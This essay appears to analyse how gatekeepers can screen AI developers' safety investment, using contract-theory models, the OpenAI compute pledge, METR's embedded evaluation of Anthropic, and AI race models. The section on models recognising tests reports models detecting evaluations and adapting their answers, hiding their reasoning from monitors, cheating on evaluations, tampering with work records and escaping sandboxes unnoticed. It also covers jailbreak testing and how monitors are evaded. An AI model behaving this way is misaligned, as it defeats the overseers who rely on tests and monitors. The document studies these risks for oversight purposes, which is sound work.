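When candidates manipulate, the gatekeeper's best policy is to make the tests stricter and give them in a fixed order. The gatekeeper in the model insists on admitting nobody unqualified, which requires stricter tests under any procedure. Stricter tests also shut out some qualified candidates who find manipulation too difficult. A fixed order is easier to exploit, so it lets more of these candidates through. If candidates can first send a message about themselves and the gatekeeper chooses the tests accordingly, a fixed order can admit every qualified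 candidate and nobody else.

A gatekeeper that expects real improvement should therefore test one frozen version of the model for everything at once, so that the developer can't tune one version to refuse dangerous requests and another to give honest answers. But the gatekeeper has to know whether the developer will improve the model or imitate improvement. The developer will choose whichever is cheaper, which in the running example is imitation.

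A stricter test helps with this only if it makes imitation more expensive. At a λ of 0.1, the developer would do the real work if imitation cost more than 52, even with no risk of being caught. Making a test harder might not raise that cost at all if the developer has already learned to game it. Qiu and Shan's gatekeeper also puts keeping out unqualified candidates before everything else, whereas in the running example even an unprotected release is worth 400 to everyone.

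### Investment before the terms apply

Some safety investment happens before there is a model to test. For example, a developer may build testing tools or train staff, which makes later safety work cheaper. Economists have studied this kind of investment mainly in procurement, where a buyer doesn't know its suppliers' costs. The buyer usually does best by buying less than the efficient amount from high-cost suppliers, because this reduces the profit that low-cost suppliers can make by claiming to have high costs.

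*Sequential Screening with Type-Enhancing Investment* (Liu and Lu, 2022) adds a first stage in which the supplier can secretly invest to become more efficient. The inefficiency then shrinks if each unit of investment costs more than the last. If the cost per unit is constant and the investment is effective enough, the inefficiency disappears, and the buyer minimises its own costs by choosing what is best for society.

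Wang (2026), in *Contracting for Information*, studies a case closer to safety testing, in which someone hires a researcher to run an experiment. The researcher can first make a hidden investment that raises the chance of having low costs. They will do so only if

(increase in that chance) × (extra profit from having low costs) ≥ cost of the investment

For example, if the investment costs 6 and raises the chance of low costs from 40% to 70%, the researcher will find it worthwhile only if a low-cost researcher earns at least 20 more profit than a high-cost one. The client never sees the investment but can induce it by offering a contract with that difference in profit. With two possible cost levels, the client sometimes chooses not to, even when the investment would increase the two sides' combined profit, because part of the benefit goes to the researcher. With three levels, the client may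 induce too much investment.

At a release gate, the developer pays for its own safety work, so it keeps the whole saving from better tools and has good reason to invest in them. The theory in the previous section recommends that the gatekeeper raise the pass mark whenever safety work becomes cheaper, but a developer that expects this will invest less in becoming efficient. Wang also assumes that payment can depend on which experiment the researcher runs, and treats the results as an upper bound on what the client could achieve with less information. Outsiders at a release gate often can't verify which experiment the developer ran.

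### Money that the researcher can divert

If nobody can see how researchers use their funding, the lack of a result at the end of a stage could mean either that the method is bad or that the researchers spent the money on something else.

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) models an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money to find out whether a project is any good. A good project has a fixed chance of succeeding in each month of work and a bad one has none, so both sides become more pessimistic with every month without success. The entrepreneur can also pocket the month's money.

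Suppose a month of work costs 1, success is worth 100, and a good project has a 10% chance of succeeding each month. The work is worth its cost as long as the project has at least a 10% chance of being good. But the investor must expect to get back 1, and the entrepreneur must expect at least 1 from honest work, since they could keep the month's funding instead of doing the work. The expected prize from each month must therefore be at least 2, so funding stops when the chance that the project is good falls below 20%. If the project starts with even odds of being good, funding stops after 14 months without success, although 21 months would have been worthwhile.

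Success ends the funding, which gives the entrepreneur another reason to stall. An honest entrepreneur gives up the chance to pocket future payments, so the contract must include a reward large enough to make up for this. When the project can't support that reward, the investor releases the money more slowly so that the entrepreneur gains less from delay.

Bergemann and Hege compare an investor who sees how the entrepreneur uses the money, but can't prove it to a court, with one who can't see it at all. The second arrangement is better. An informed investor who sees the entrepreneur pocket a month's money knows that the month revealed nothing about the project. The project is as promising as before, so the investor is willing to fund it again, and the entrepreneur can count on that. An uninformed investor assumes that the entrepreneur did the work without success and becomes more pessimistic,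 so an entrepreneur who pockets the money uses up one of a limited number of chances. The entrepreneur profits from knowing more than the investor, but in this model the discipline imposed by limited chances always matters more.

A gatekeeper that follows a developer closely could have the same problem. If it sees that the developer wasted its first six months, it also sees that the method still deserves a proper trial, and grants an extension. This is a reason to set firm deadlines rather than to monitor less. The result depends on the investor being unable to commit to stopping, and Bergemann and Hege note that informed funding would do better if the project had a sufficiently short fixed time limit. A release usually has some such limit.

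### Progress reports that nobody can check

A funder could ask the researchers how the work is going. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status. Green and Taylor still find that a funder should ask for reports, as long as it carefully designs the consequences of what researchers report.

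The project needs two breakthroughs. Only the researcher sees the first, while everyone can verify the second, which completes the project. The researcher can secretly divert the funding at any time, in which case the project makes no progress.

If a project needs two breakthroughs and has a single deadline, a researcher who has not had the first will stop working before the deadline and divert the remaining money. When little time is left, halving it roughly quarters the chance of two breakthroughs but only halves the money left to divert, so diverting eventually becomes more attractive. A separate deadline for the first breakthrough would solve this if the funder could verify the breakthrough. Since the funder can't, a researcher without one would claim it just before that deadline and divert the money from then on.

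The best contract has what Green and Taylor call a soft deadline, when the funder asks whether the first breakthrough has happened. If the researcher says yes, they get a fixed and fairly short time to finish. If they say no, the project goes on probation, and the funder may cancel it at any moment, with the same probability each month, until the researcher reports a breakthrough.

For example, a project might be worth 10 million dollars and cost 1 million a year, all of which the researcher could divert. Each breakthrough takes an honest researcher a year on average. Under Green and Taylor's formulas, the soft deadline is about 24 months, and a researcher who reports a breakthrough gets another 16 months. A project on probation is cancelled after 16 months on average, so an honest researcher who enters probation has a 43% chance of losing the project before the first breakthrough.

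A false claim of progress would let the researcher divert 16 months of funding, about 1.3 million dollars. An honest researcher on probation can expect to earn exactly the same amount, so the researcher gains nothing by lying. A researcher who has made the breakthrough prefers to report it, because staying silent risks cancellation. The project succeeds 83% of the time. It would be worth 8 million dollars with an honest researcher and no cancellation. Of that, the funder expects to keep about 3.4 million and the researcher 3.3 million, and the rest is lost to cancellations.

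The delay of 52 after a failed pilot works on the same principle. Whoever sets the rules has to adjust the consequences until the party reporting does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. Green and Taylor's researcher exaggerates progress because progress earns more time, while the developer in the running example hides a success because success brings an obligation to spend 100.

Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains from making reports slightly burdensome to submit, for example by requiring some paperwork, and from making the first stage moderately harder than the second. The funder doesn't gain from hiding the first breakthrough from the researcher as well.

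A researcher who writes the reporting rules will choose ones that prolong funding. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022), a start-up decides what it will reveal about a two-stage project and wants the investor to keep paying for as long as possible. If the project looks promising, the start-up promises to report only its completion. It won't promise to admit a missed milestone at an interim date unless the investor would otherwise refuse to fund the project. Developers with the most attractive models may therefore be the least willing to promise to report bad news, and a gatekeeper that wants this promise should get it before agreeing to anything else.

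All three models rely on a final success that the funder can recognise, and Green and Taylor's researcher is paid only when that success occurs. Safety work has no such success, and the closest equivalent is a harmless release, which real work makes only eight percentage points more likely. If the gatekeeper paid developers for a harmless release, the payment would have to be at least 400 to offset the 32 that a developer with a λ of 0.1 gains from undetected imitation.

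### An option to own

Courts can't verify most investments, but they can verify that one party paid another. *Sequential Investments and Options to Own* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1998) shows that a contract can work even if courts can verify only the payment. In its model, one company invests in an asset and owns it. A second company sees that investment, makes its own investment, and may then buy the asset at a price the two agreed on at the start.

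Suppose a small company builds a tool for testing AI models, and a large one must then spend money fitting it to its own systems. The tool is useless without the large company's work. Suppose also that the tool's value rises with the cube root of each company's investment. It is best for each to invest 100, which makes the tool worth 300. They agree on an option price of 200, which is the 300 minus the large company's investment. The table shows what happens at three levels of investment by the small company.

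| Small company invests | Tool's value to the large company, after its own investment | Does it buy at 200? | Small company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 160 | No | −64 |
| 100 | 200 | Yes | 100 |
| 125 | 224 | Yes | 75 |

The contract doesn't specify how much the small company invests. If the small company invests too little, the large one declines to buy, and the small one is left with a tool it can't use. If it invests too much, it still gets only 200, so the extra investment is wasted.

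The result holds even if the companies can renegotiate. After an investment of 64, both would gain by agreeing on a lower price. But even if the small company captured the whole gain, it would end up with 96, less than the 100 it earns by investing properly. The result also holds if the tool's value is slightly uncertain, as long as the companies set the price low enough that the large one always buys after a proper investment.

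The option's timing matters more, because the large company must still hold the option after making its own investment. If the option expired earlier, the large company could let it lapse and bargain for a lower price. With an even split of the gains, the price would fall to 100, and the small company would have nothing left after its investment. Nöldeke and Schmidt suggest a form of convertible debt to prevent this. The large company pays the 200 at the start and, once it has invested, chooses between the asset and its money back.

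The arrangement works only if the buyer can see what the seller invested, or at least what the asset is now worth. Most of the value must lie in something that can change hands, such as a machine or a patent. Owning the asset must give the buyer enough reason to do its own part well, and the seller must be badly off if the buyer declines.

Suppose a public body takes the buyer's place in the running example. It has an option to buy the model for 880. If it buys, it collects the 1,000 from the release and compensates everyone for any damage. After the full programme, the model is worth exactly 880 to the public body, so it buys, and the developer makes 780 after paying for the programme. Without the programme, the model is worth 400 to the public body, so it declines. But a developer with a λ of 0.1 does better in this case, because it can release the model itself and make 940.

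The option therefore needs a gate that bars the developer from releasing the model unless the public body buys it. A developer that skips the programme is then left with nothing. Even if the two sides renegotiated, an unprotected model would earn the developer at most 400, less than 780. In theory, this restores efficient investment without anyone having to prove in court what the developer did.

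A regulator could seldom use the option. It would need 880 million dollars for a single model and the ability to run the business it had bought. Much of the value might stay with the developer's engineers, who understand the model and could leave. A regulator also doesn't collect the revenue or pay for the damage, so it lacks the buyer's reason to value the model accurately. Most importantly, the option replaces proof, but the buyer still has to observe whether the model is safe. A regulator that couldn't tell imitation from real safety work would pay 880 million dollars for either.

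Two companies trading a safety tool are much closer to Nöldeke and Schmidt's assumptions. The buyer can try the tool on its own models and will lose money if it misjudges the tool's value. A contract between the two companies can ensure that somebody builds a good tool, but it can't make the buyer use the tool properly before a release.

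## What outsiders can check about AI safety work

Real gatekeepers see part of a developer's safety work, though in the calculations so far they could see either all of it or none. Safety work leaves behind invoices, logs of chip use, payrolls, test results and software, and a developer can fake some of these much more easily than others.

| What a gatekeeper might check | Who can see it | What proof exists | How a developer could imitate it |
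| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money and compute (computing power) | Managers and finance staff | Invoices, logs of chip use | File other research under "safety" |
| Staff time | Managers and colleagues | Payroll, team lists, published work | Give product engineers a safety title |
| Tests run | The team that ran them | Test logs; outsiders can repeat some tests | Train the model on the tests, or report only the good results |
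| Safeguards installed | Security staff, and to some extent anyone who uses the model | Attacks by outside testers | Protect only the uses that testers look at |
| Whether the model is safer | Nobody directly | Behaviour in tests and after release | Train the model to behave well under test conditions |

Spending is the easiest part of AI safety work for outsiders to count. An auditor with access to the accounts can confirm that a developer paid 100 million dollars for computing power, but not that the money made any model safer.

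Similarly, outsiders can easily check a list of staff names, but it doesn't show how those people spent the year. Asking the staff doesn't establish much either. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and how the questions were framed, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

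### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

Outsiders can do little with a figure for promised safety spending, as the industry's best-known promise shows. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team with four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The opening paragraph dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the post committed the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

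Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune), Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to the promised 20%. The team got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

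The team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

OpenAI told US senators in a 2024 letter that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment had always covered "safety efforts happening across our company", rather than one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman said the same in public.

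The letter is partly right that the 20% was not meant for one team alone. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to share the work, and it never clearly reserved the compute for one of them. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than AI safety, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. A reader in 2023 would not have guessed that those efforts could count towards the 20%.

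The schedule was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the amount, and listed several possibilities. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023. The team's share could then have been any of these:

| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
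| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

An allocation of 1% to 2% in the first year breaks the promise under either of the even schedules. Under the back-loaded schedule, it is exactly on track, and nobody could show a breach before July 2027. But the team no longer exists, so it can't receive the 17 units in the fourth year. The promise can be kept under that schedule only if other teams' work counts, as OpenAI maintained in its letter.

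It also matters what the 20% was a percentage of. The announcement referred to compute secured "to date", a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the pledged compute would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. The senators asked about 20% of the company's "computing resources", which would be a far larger promise. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not received. Because the pledge covered only chips secured by mid-2023, OpenAI could even argue that it had promised old hardware.

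The team probably got far less than 20%. Several sources agree on this, and the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, complained publicly about struggling for compute. This may or may not have broken OpenAI's promise, depending on exactly what the company committed to.

People on the team could see the shortfall, but few were free to talk about it. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was changing the paperwork. A gatekeeper that relies on employees to expose hidden underinvestment needs to know what agreements they have signed.

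If the New Yorker's figure is right, the team had between a twentieth and a tenth of the compute it expected. In the running example, a programme that received 5 or 10 of its 100 would achieve nothing. The real team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

### What a log of chip use can show

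Better wording would have fixed most of these problems, but it would not have settled which research counts as safety research. Compute records do little to settle that either.

They are more useful for separating training from serving customers. Serving leaves evidence outside the data centre, in customers' bills, and the load on the chips rises and falls with the customers' day. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks and ends with a new model. The two have become somewhat harder to tell apart, because much of today's training has a model attempt tasks repeatedly, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. Free users and the company's own staff also use models without being billed. Still, an auditor can compare the chips' total output with what customers received and ask the developer to explain the difference.

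No similar comparison exists for safety and capability research, which may share the same chips, software and even training run. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the current techniques for aligning AI. With this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. This also makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers, so a company could charge the whole cost to safety without lying outright. The Superalignment team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and a system that could do that job could probably do a lot of capability research too. The difference between the two kinds of research is their purpose, which a log of chip use doesn't record.

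Relabelling planned research as safety work is even cheaper than the imitation in the previous section, which cost 20. Suppose a gate requires only proof that the developer spent 100 on safety. A developer with a λ of 0.1 could relabel 100 of research it was going to do anyway and make 940 from the release, compared with 888 if it ran the real programme. If the only penalty for being caught were having to do the work late, at a cost of 50, an auditor would have to catch about half of such cases to deter relabelling. Gan's proposal to require that a share of compute go to safety has the same weakness.

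An auditor who could read the research plans and question the engineers would do better than one who had only the logs.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR had roughly that kind of access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

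METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models improve themselves quickly may advance faster than its precautions. METR was not auditing safety spending, but the material it saw would be a good start for such an audit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that material, which includes the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff.

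METR's people spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. Such a check is very cheap compared with a safety programme that costs 100 million dollars, and the main obstacle is getting permission.

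METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could check only part of its reasoning. The report opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, and it had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

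Anthropic's research became observable to METR but not verifiable to anyone else, as the first section defines those terms. A regulator could base a rule on METR's verdict, but it would be relying on METR's judgment rather than on evidence it could examine itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned against such reliance about six weeks earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to form their own views on difficult scientific questions from the published evidence, without having to trust the evaluators' judgment. Cotra also expects redactions to make full transparency impossible.

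Even so, the access revealed something the public could not have known. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

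In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low that July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second point is important for a gate because a threshold affects what a developer does only if somebody notices when a model crosses it.

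METR's reviews of Anthropic seem to be more than a formality. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR found that the report containing the staff survey did not adequately support its conclusion. Because METR's verdicts differ between documents, each one provides some information.

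Anthropic cooperated with all of this. After a pilot review in 2025, METR said its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A developer that chooses what to show, and can later redact what the reviewer publishes, could make imitation hard to spot. The developers that agree to such reviews may also be the ones with the least to hide.

### Safeguards that outsiders can attack

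Outsiders can check some safeguards without relying on anyone's account or good faith, and the best example is protection against misuse. Many models refuse dangerous requests, and testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the refusals. The UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some bypass.

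Jailbreak testing by outsiders works well as a check because the testers produce the evidence themselves. A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguard can fail, and the hours it took give a rough measure of how much skill and patience an attacker needs. The testers hardly need to know what the developer spent on the safeguard. The developer could give them a better-protected version than it releases, but they can repeat the attack on the public version afterwards.

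The check is weaker when testers find nothing, since someone with more time or a new idea might still succeed. It also covers only the dangers that come from a model's users.

Safeguards inside the company are harder to check. AI developers now rely on monitors, which are often AI models, to watch the agents that work on their internal systems. A developer's statement that "we have a monitor" could mean very little. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks the statement into claims that an evaluator could test one at a time. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. An evaluator could check coverage by comparing a list of where agents run with a list of where monitors run. Testing detection takes more work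 because someone has to stage misbehaviour and see whether the monitors flag it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Its example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than any test of a final version. A gatekeeper that examines only the finished model is poorly placed to prevent that sort of harm, however good its tests are.

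### When a model recognises the test

A gatekeeper wants to know above all whether the model is safe, and its main evidence is how the model behaves in tests. That evidence is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, reported that some had weakened faster than AISI expected.

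In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI has found in its own tests that agents write down much less of their reasoning once they have been told about a monitor. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

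The 96% is not the share of results that are wrong, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and may not act differently if it does. But a simple calculation shows how much recognising the test could weaken a pass as evidence of safety. The model in the running example has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw without the full programme. Suppose the test exposes 80% of flawed models that don't recognise they are being tested, and none of those that do. Sound models always pass.

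| Chance that a flawed model recognises the test | Share of flawed models caught | Chance of a flaw in a model that passes | Expected harm from releasing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 2.2% | 130 |
| 50% | 40% | 6.3% | 375 |
| 96% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 583 |

In the bottom row, which is close to a worst case, the gatekeeper learns almost nothing from a pass, because expected harm was 600 before anyone ran the test. Raising the pass mark would not help, because a flawed model that detects the test would also meet the higher mark, and the models most likely to fail would be sound ones that make occasional mistakes.

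The effect is the same as with imitation, but no developer has to choose it or pay for it. It can happen whatever the value of λ, because even a developer that bore all of the harm, and so wanted an accurate answer, could get a false one from both the pilot and the final test. Training can unintentionally make this worse. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

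This problem affects comparisons between models less, provided both models recognise tests equally often. AISI earlier found that Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to show the same behaviour. AISI qualified these results, partly because models may recognise when they are being evaluated. If newer models recognise tests more often than older ones, they could score better without behaving better outside tests.

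Test results can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model that exploits a loophole in a task can appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of its capability evaluations. At a two-stage gate, this error leads a developer to add safeguards it may not need, which is wasteful but much less dangerous than approving a flawed model.

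Testers can look for both problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. This is getting harder because models can now do more without writing anything down. When AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

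If a model's reasoning is no use, a monitor has to rely on the model's actions. AISI tested such a monitor by asking models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the most weakly protected version of the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

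AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's experience offers some support for this. Its agents have tried to tamper with records of their own work and to weaken the monitoring of internal systems, but in those cases their written reasoning was still transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered it.

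More realistic tests would also help, since a model can recognise a test from inconsistencies in the data or in its tools' responses. Besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Ordinary work for the company's own engineers gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, so records of that work may be better evidence than a test score. But an outside gatekeeper can see those records only if the developer allows it.

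## How rivals and business customers change the decision

A developer that delays its release to do safety work may lose customers to a rival as well as time. In the running example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a competitor launches during the full programme and takes business worth 200. The delay then costs the developer 50 on average, on top of the 100 for the work. After a successful pilot, the developer funds the programme only if 480λ is at least 150, so it needs a λ of 0.31 instead of 0.21. The pilot is worth running if

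40% × (480λ − 150) ≥ 10

which raises the λ it needs from 0.26 to 0.36.

If the competitor serves the lost customers equally well and equally safely, it gains what the developer loses, so the staged plan is still worth 142 to everyone combined. But a developer with a λ of 0.3 now skips the pilot, which it would have run without a rival.

Preemption means acting early for fear of being overtaken. Suppose a firm's project costs 100 and the firm, without rivals, would do best to wait until the project was worth 143. If an identical firm could take the project first and leave it with nothing, each firm would rather invest at 142 than let the other invest at 143. Each would then rather invest at 141, and so on down to 100, where investing first no longer brings any profit and the value of waiting is gone.

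Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, traces this reasoning to work from the 1980s and notes an exception. Weeds (2002) found that if the technology is risky and volatile enough, rivals may all hold back at first and then race.

### Two developers with the same choice

Suppose two developers, each with a λ of 0.3, have both run a successful pilot. If only one runs the full programme, it loses business worth 50 to the other. The table shows what a developer gains compared with both releasing immediately.

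| | Rival runs the programme | Rival skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer runs the programme | 44 | −6 |
| Developer skips it | 50 | 0 |

The developer is better off by 6 if it skips the programme, whatever the rival does. Both therefore skip it and gain nothing, although each would gain 44 if both ran it. Any λ between 0.21 and 0.31 leads to this prisoner's dilemma.

Two developers that compete over one model after another can deter each other from skipping the programme. Each can threaten to skip it on all future models if the other skips it on this one. The threat works as long as a developer gives the next release at least 12% of the weight it gives the current one. But a rival that skips the programme and launches early can claim that it finished the work quickly. If it takes three releases to discover that the rival skipped it, the required weight rises to at least 49%, and if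 nobody ever discovers it, the threat doesn't work at all.

### A race with one winner

Tan models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the first to deploy (the leader) keeps a share 1 − S and the other (the follower) gets S. Tan expects S to be close to zero. With probability 1 − π the system causes a global catastrophe, which costs each player D no matter which of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

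leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player is indifferent between leading and following when the two are equal. The catastrophe term is the same on both sides, so it drops out, leaving

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Above this value, a player would rather deploy than let the other do so, however large D is.

To put numbers on this, let I be 100, π be 90% and S be zero.

| Value of the system at which... | D = 6,000 | D = 12,000 |
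| --- | --- | --- |
| a player would rather lead than follow | 111 | 111 |
| deployment pays for the leader, counting its own risk | 778 | 1,444 |
| deployment pays for both players combined | 1,444 | 2,778 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". At a value of 500 and a D of 6,000, a player expects to lose 250 by deploying and 600 by letting the other player deploy. A worse catastrophe only widens the region and doesn't deter anyone.

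But neither player loses anything if neither deploys, so the argument holds only if each expects the other to deploy. Tan contrasts the model with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's view, that study describes the choice before a race begins, and restraint is no longer realistic once the race is under way. Tan seems to dismiss restraint too quickly. If both players expected the value to stay at 500, each could hold back, knowing that the other would lose by deploying. But if the value is rising and each expects the other to deploy at 778, each wants to deploy just before that. Fear of the other moving first then lowers the value at which they deploy, step by step, to 111, as it did for the two investing firms.

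The result also depends on the players suffering equally. If the follower lost only three quarters as much as the leader in a catastrophe, the value at which a player would rather lead would rise from 111 to 278. If the follower lost nothing, that value would be 778 and the suicide region would disappear. Tan lists equal suffering among the model's limitations. The assumption fits a catastrophe that spares nobody, but most harm from AI falls unevenly. In the running example, the developer pays a share λ of the damage from its own flaw and its rival pays nothing, so the loss does not cancel out when the developer compares leading with following.

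Even in Tan's model, players care a little about safety, because a failed system brings no prize. If π fell from 90% to 50%, the value at which a player prefers to lead would rise from 111 to 200. This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a limited disaster, would do little to slow the race. Besides convincing players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, such a disaster could convince them that their systems are less safe, and that second belief does affect the decision.

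A player that thinks its rival is careless has another reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own system is 90% safe and the rival's only 85%. Letting the rival go first then adds 5% of 6,000, or 300, to its expected loss. That is more than the deployment cost of 100, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls the 300 a "saviour premium". Each player can believe that the other is less safe, and with such beliefs a larger D does speed up the race.

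Safety investment is never hidden in Tan's main model, because a system's safety depends only on how long the research has lasted, and both players know the formula. In reality, players that can't check each other's safety work seem more likely to overrate their own, which would make the saviour premium more common. Tan argues that a player that knows its rival is far behind can take its time, but that the same knowledge could make players rush near the end of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues that players may skimp on safety if they know too much about a rival's progress.

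Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If a catastrophe would cost each player 6,000 (D), guaranteeing the loser about 46% of the system's value would make players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both combined. Making only the leader liable would have the same effect, but the liability would have to be 12,000, twice D. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much collateral against global ruin.

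### When rivals slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also assume that a disaster hits both competitors, yet they find that more danger can lead to more restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop their AI's capabilities and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily on its own, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits.

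Firms are pacing if they advance together at the speed of safety, and racing if they go at full speed. Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability. The table covers the simplest case, in which the risk is the same however far the leading firm is ahead of safety.

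| Risk of disaster per unit of time | With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 | What can last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
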